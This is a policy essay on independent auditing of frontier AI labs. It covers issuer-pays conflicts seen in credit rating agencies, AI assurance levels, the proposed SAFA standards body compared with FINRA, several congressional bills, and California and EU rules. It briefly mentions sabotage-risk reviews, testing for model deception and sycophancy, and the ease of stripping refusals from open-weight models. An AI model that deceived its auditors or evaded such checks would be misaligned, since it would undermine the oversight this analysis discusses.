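Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s the big agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds, partly because investors could photocopy a rating and pass it on. An AI safety tester that relied on selling its results would have the same problem.

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, which let researchers measure the effect of the switch. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that would bring in larger fees or had weaker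 issuers.

The 2008 financial crisis is the more famous but less clear-cut example. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year were later downgraded. The rating agencies wanted the banks' business, but they also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

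*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. An issuer that can choose between raters is more likely to get a favorable rating, even if every rater is honest. Suppose three honest AI auditors would each independently have a 50% chance of approving a borderline lab. A lab that could get a preliminary opinion from each before hiring one would have an 87.5% chance of finding at least one that would approve it.

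Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of companies became more informative once Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors rather than the companies it rates, started rating them too. This suggests that auditors hired by the labs would be more careful if a tester funded by someone else also published results on the same models.

In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical solution, a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced the board with a study, and regulators never adopted the idea. The Gujarat results came out in 2013.

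### Whether labs act on outside findings

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could fine a plant or shut it down, whereas most outside evaluators of AI can only publish their findings and hope the lab responds.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined how often labs respond to outside evaluators' findings. It reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers that might point to a credible hazard, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a step such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company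 had to link it publicly to the finding.

Labs didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the warnings, because a company might fix a fault without announcing it or without crediting the people who found it. Lawyers may prefer that, since announcing a fix means admitting that the fault existed. But outsiders can't tell whether an unannounced fix has been made, and a hospital choosing between two models needs to know.

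Governments did little in response to the adverse findings. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 had some documented effect on policy, but only one led to binding action.

Labs could improve this record with little extra work by responding publicly to each finding. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, along with what OpenAI had done about them. If auditors did this for every lab and then retested the fixes, readers could compare how quickly companies fix serious faults. This may be fairer than comparing the number of faults, because auditors usually find more when a lab gives them better access.

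### Pooled funding, rotation and levels of assurance

Labs could pay for their audits without choosing who gets the money. Publicly traded American companies pay a levy, based on their market value, to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit them. If the accord's six signatories each paid about $12 million into a similar pool, the total would match what METR raised from donors in half a year. The formula for each lab's share would have to be fixed in advance so that a lab couldn't cut its payment after a bad report. Insurers could also contribute, as they do to crash tests.

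The pool would remove an auditor's financial reason to please the lab only if someone other than the lab also assigned the auditor. Otherwise the auditor would still need the lab to choose it again the next year.

Rotation, which means making companies change auditors regularly, is a weaker remedy. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change their accounting firm after ten years, though countries can allow extensions. American law requires only the partner in charge of the audit to step down, after five years. A new auditor takes time to learn how a company works. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that accounting fraud was more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no increase when auditors stayed for a long time. AI auditors would have even more to learn at each lab, and few organisations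 could take over. Labs could instead keep an auditor for about three years while a second one checks its work.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits to carry a label showing how thorough they were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with many colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies on a good deal of information from the company. At the highest level, the auditor would verify the company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive it. Brundage and his colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones.

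Current practice is near the bottom of this scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. It also notes that outside assessors have paid little attention to how companies govern risk, and that companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to recheck them. An audit under the White House accord could therefore be out of date within weeks.

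Labels like these would have made the accord harder to satisfy with a token audit. The companies could have promised an AAL-1 audit by a certain date, and anyone could have checked whether they got one. But an assurance level describes the auditor's work, not the model's safety, so a lab could get a terrible result from a thorough audit. A buyer could also rank the models of two labs at the same level only if their auditors had run the same tests.

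## A standards authority founded by the labs, and the bills in Congress

The auditors the labs have promised to hire under the White House accord still have no common rules to apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body to write some. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would give much of the job to the Commerce Department instead.

### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

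The plan began on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive researchers and a lot of computing power. The federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

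The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any lab whose model exceeded them would count as a frontier lab, whatever its country. Labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The labs would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own hidden tests later and to update the set perhaps every quarter. One organisation would then give every frontier lab the same tests, though Hassabis didn't say whether it would publish the scores.

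Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hoped to have his proposed AI watchdog running by the end of the year and called the signals from the Trump administration "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week, the administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger agency, comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day.

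The White House drafted an executive order but never issued it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft lacked support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts could be true, since opposition from such prominent executives could have cost the order support among officials. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

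On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The other details come from unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said the body would tentatively be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and would launch in late 2026 or early 2027. They also said it would start without government oversight, which is the biggest change from Hassabis's essay.

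The companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a budget or a list of members by early December.

### Whether SAFA would test models

According to the same unnamed sources, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and turn the labs' earlier promises into specific standards. It would also decide who is qualified to audit a lab. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that the founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself.

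If SAFA only certifies auditors, readers could still get several audits that use different tests. Certification would show that an auditor was competent, but two competent auditors can get different scores for the same model, as the government institutes did with Llama 3.1. SAFA could fix this without testing models itself by writing one test protocol and requiring every certified auditor to use it.

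If SAFA tests models, it will have to divide the work with CAISI, which already tests them for the US government. 李 reports that some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models adequately and want to add to its existing tests. A sensible division would leave weapons and cyberattacks to CAISI, which can use classified information, and give SAFA subjects such as deception and sycophancy, which don't require a security clearance. But CAISI may not be a stable partner. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described how officials at CAISI, which now has a new name, had been asked to report informally to the White House.

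The people under discussion for senior posts already have ties to the organisations SAFA would deal with. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser, founded METR, which SAFA might have to certify as an auditor. Paul Christiano, another possible adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The founders have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before he advised the White House on AI. 李 cautions that the working group had not contacted everyone on its list and that some may no longer be under consideration. Even so, SAFA would probably need strict recusal rules.

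### How FINRA works

SAFA's founders modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA's main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation, licensing brokers and resolving disputes.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members, but federal law gives it most of its power. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join. Members pay fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trading. FINRA's examiners inspect members' records and visit riskier firms more often. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend a broker or expel either from the industry.

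The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rule changes, inspects FINRA and hears appeals from the firms FINRA punishes.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Money | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
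| Inspection | Its own examiners | Its own tests, some with federal agencies | Undecided |
| Discipline | Fines, suspensions, expulsion | A model that failed would stay off the US market | No powers set out |
| Federal supervisor | SEC | Yes | None planned |

SAFA would therefore start without the legal powers that make FINRA effective. If a broker leaves FINRA, it generally has to stop dealing with the public, but a lab that left SAFA could keep selling its models.

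SAFA would also depend much more on each member than FINRA does, since FINRA can expel a typical member with little loss of income. If SAFA's three founders paid equal shares and one left after a bad result, SAFA would lose a third of its income.

Congress could make SAFA's tests compulsory later, but it would probably also have to add a federal supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't put a company out of business without government review.

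### How well FINRA polices brokers

FINRA's record is mixed, even with these powers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement. Roughly a third of those advisers were repeat offenders, and advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year.

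The study can't show how brokers would behave without FINRA, and it was possible only because FINRA publishes their records. Those records have gaps because some brokers have persuaded arbitrators to erase complaints. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that these brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened the procedure for erasing complaints in 2023. An AI safety authority would face similar requests from labs that wanted to remove an old failure after fixing it, and it would do better to publish the fix beside the failure.

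FINRA also missed one of the largest American frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a bank in Antigua. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted that FINRA had jurisdiction over the certificates. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and was also slow to act, so having a federal supervisor doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow up a warning.

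FINRA's examiners check thousands of similar firms against detailed rules, many of them decades old, an advantage no AI authority could copy soon. SAFA would have to write its rules from scratch while the models were changing, with advice from the companies subject to them.

### The charge that SAFA would be a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Gomez and the labs both have a commercial interest in who writes the rules.

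Hassabis's answer is that the rules would apply only to frontier models, so startups and universities would be exempt. This would protect a small company only until it built a model good enough to compete with the founders' models. It would then have to meet standards the founders had helped write. Preparing for the tests could also take a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. If it costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion a year and 5% for one that earns $100 million. Basing fees on revenue, as FINRA does, would make membership more affordable for smaller labs but would not reduce the cost of preparing.

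Founders who used SAFA to shut out a competitor could also face an antitrust suit. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone and teleprinter lines to a Texas securities dealer without giving him an explanation or a hearing. The exchange was liable under antitrust law even though a federal statute required it to regulate its members. SAFA would have no such statute to cite in its defense. Its legal risk would be lower if it published its criteria, let rejected companies appeal, and left customers free to buy models that had not passed.

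### Open-weight models

李 reports that SAFA would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of assessments, but could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that these developers would have little say in standards that might eventually bind them.

Some standards would suit closed models much better than open ones. Hassabis wants labs to help fix serious vulnerabilities after release. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT overnight, but a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies. A rule that every lab must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would amount to a ban on open weights above the threshold. Such a ban may be justified, since anyone can strip the refusals from a downloaded model, but three companies that mostly sell closed models are badly placed to decide that. Hassabis's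 plan to put open-source representatives on the board would help if the founders couldn't outvote them on questions like this.

Leaving open models out of the tests would be a mistake as well. UK AISI's tests showed that the best open models are only months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, so an exempt model could soon be as dangerous as one SAFA had already examined. SAFA could download and test open models without their developers joining, as CAISI did with DeepSeek.

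### Opposition from Meta and Nvidia, and from critics who want more

Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the standards body. Huang has called predictions of disaster from AI "irresponsible" and unscientific. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips the labs train on, so it would lose sales if a safety body slowed development. Hassabis has suggested that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

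Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the talks. They evidently accept some outside checking, at least when each company can hire its own auditor. SAFA could start without them, but a comparison that omitted Meta would be less useful to buyers. Elon Musk's xAI is not among the founders either, and Musk wants the labs to review each other directly instead.

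Other critics think an industry body would do too little. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, Steele (2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. In September, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by the technology policy group ARI (2026), asks Congress to have the government set binding standards and to require independent audits.

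The labs can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it. An industry body could also start within months and pay salaries that a government agency can't. Those are good reasons to let SAFA begin work, but they don't answer the objection that it would have no way to deal with a member that ignored it.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, which differ over who would examine the labs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

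As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside checks at two levels, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years:

| Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework |
| Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

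An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, would carry out the continuing assessment. To get the licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, so SAFA could hardly qualify if the labs paid for it.

The developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it, so the model is still issuer-pays. But the bill has protections that the White House accord lacks. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no official chance to soften a draft. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and explain each kind of redaction. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks that improved pollution audits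 in Gujarat.

A developer that withheld access or failed to publish could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. If an IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's release, development or internal use.

The bill doesn't require a comparative test. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which discussed an earlier draft, likened verification to "an independent crash test of the products themselves", but every car in a crash-test programme hits the same barrier. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments and could include a common test, though the July text doesn't require it to.

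The bill's definition of acceptable risk would make verdicts even harder to compare. A developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits and could contribute to a $5 trillion disaster. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 would count the risk as $5 billion and approve the model, while one that puts it at one in 100 would count the risk as $50 billion and object. Both estimates might be defensible, and the developer would choose which IVO assesses its model.

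An IVO could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This should make IVOs more careful, though it may also encourage them to list every conceivable fault. The bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could show wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without some protection, but the bill offers far more than accountants get, since investors can sue an audit firm for much less.

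### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two competing bills have appeared. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

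Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would give labs a stronger reason to cooperate with their verifiers. It would also give them a stronger reason to look for lenient verifiers, unless the regulator assigned them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the labs. The labs could not choose these evaluators or threaten to replace them, and the same officials could run the same test at every lab. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private market of assessors from nothing.

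The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already works this way. It stations inspectors at each power plant and limits how long they can stay, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Resident inspectors see far more than occasional visitors do, but they too failed to notice acid eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. AI evaluators would also be hard to recruit on government pay.

None of the three would produce results soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

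### What California and the European Union require now

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Illinois went further by requiring a yearly audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which is easier to agree on than who should test the models.

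The European Union comes closer to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Under the code, a developer must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception was probably necessary when so few organisations could do the work, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started.

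The code also covers testing after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators for testing in good faith, a protection close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for in the United States. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could use it to compare them.

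OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. If the European Commission doubts a developer's evidence, its AI Office has the power to access the model and test it, or to appoint independent experts to do so. The same experts could run the same test on every company's models, though the law doesn't require the Commission to publish a comparison.
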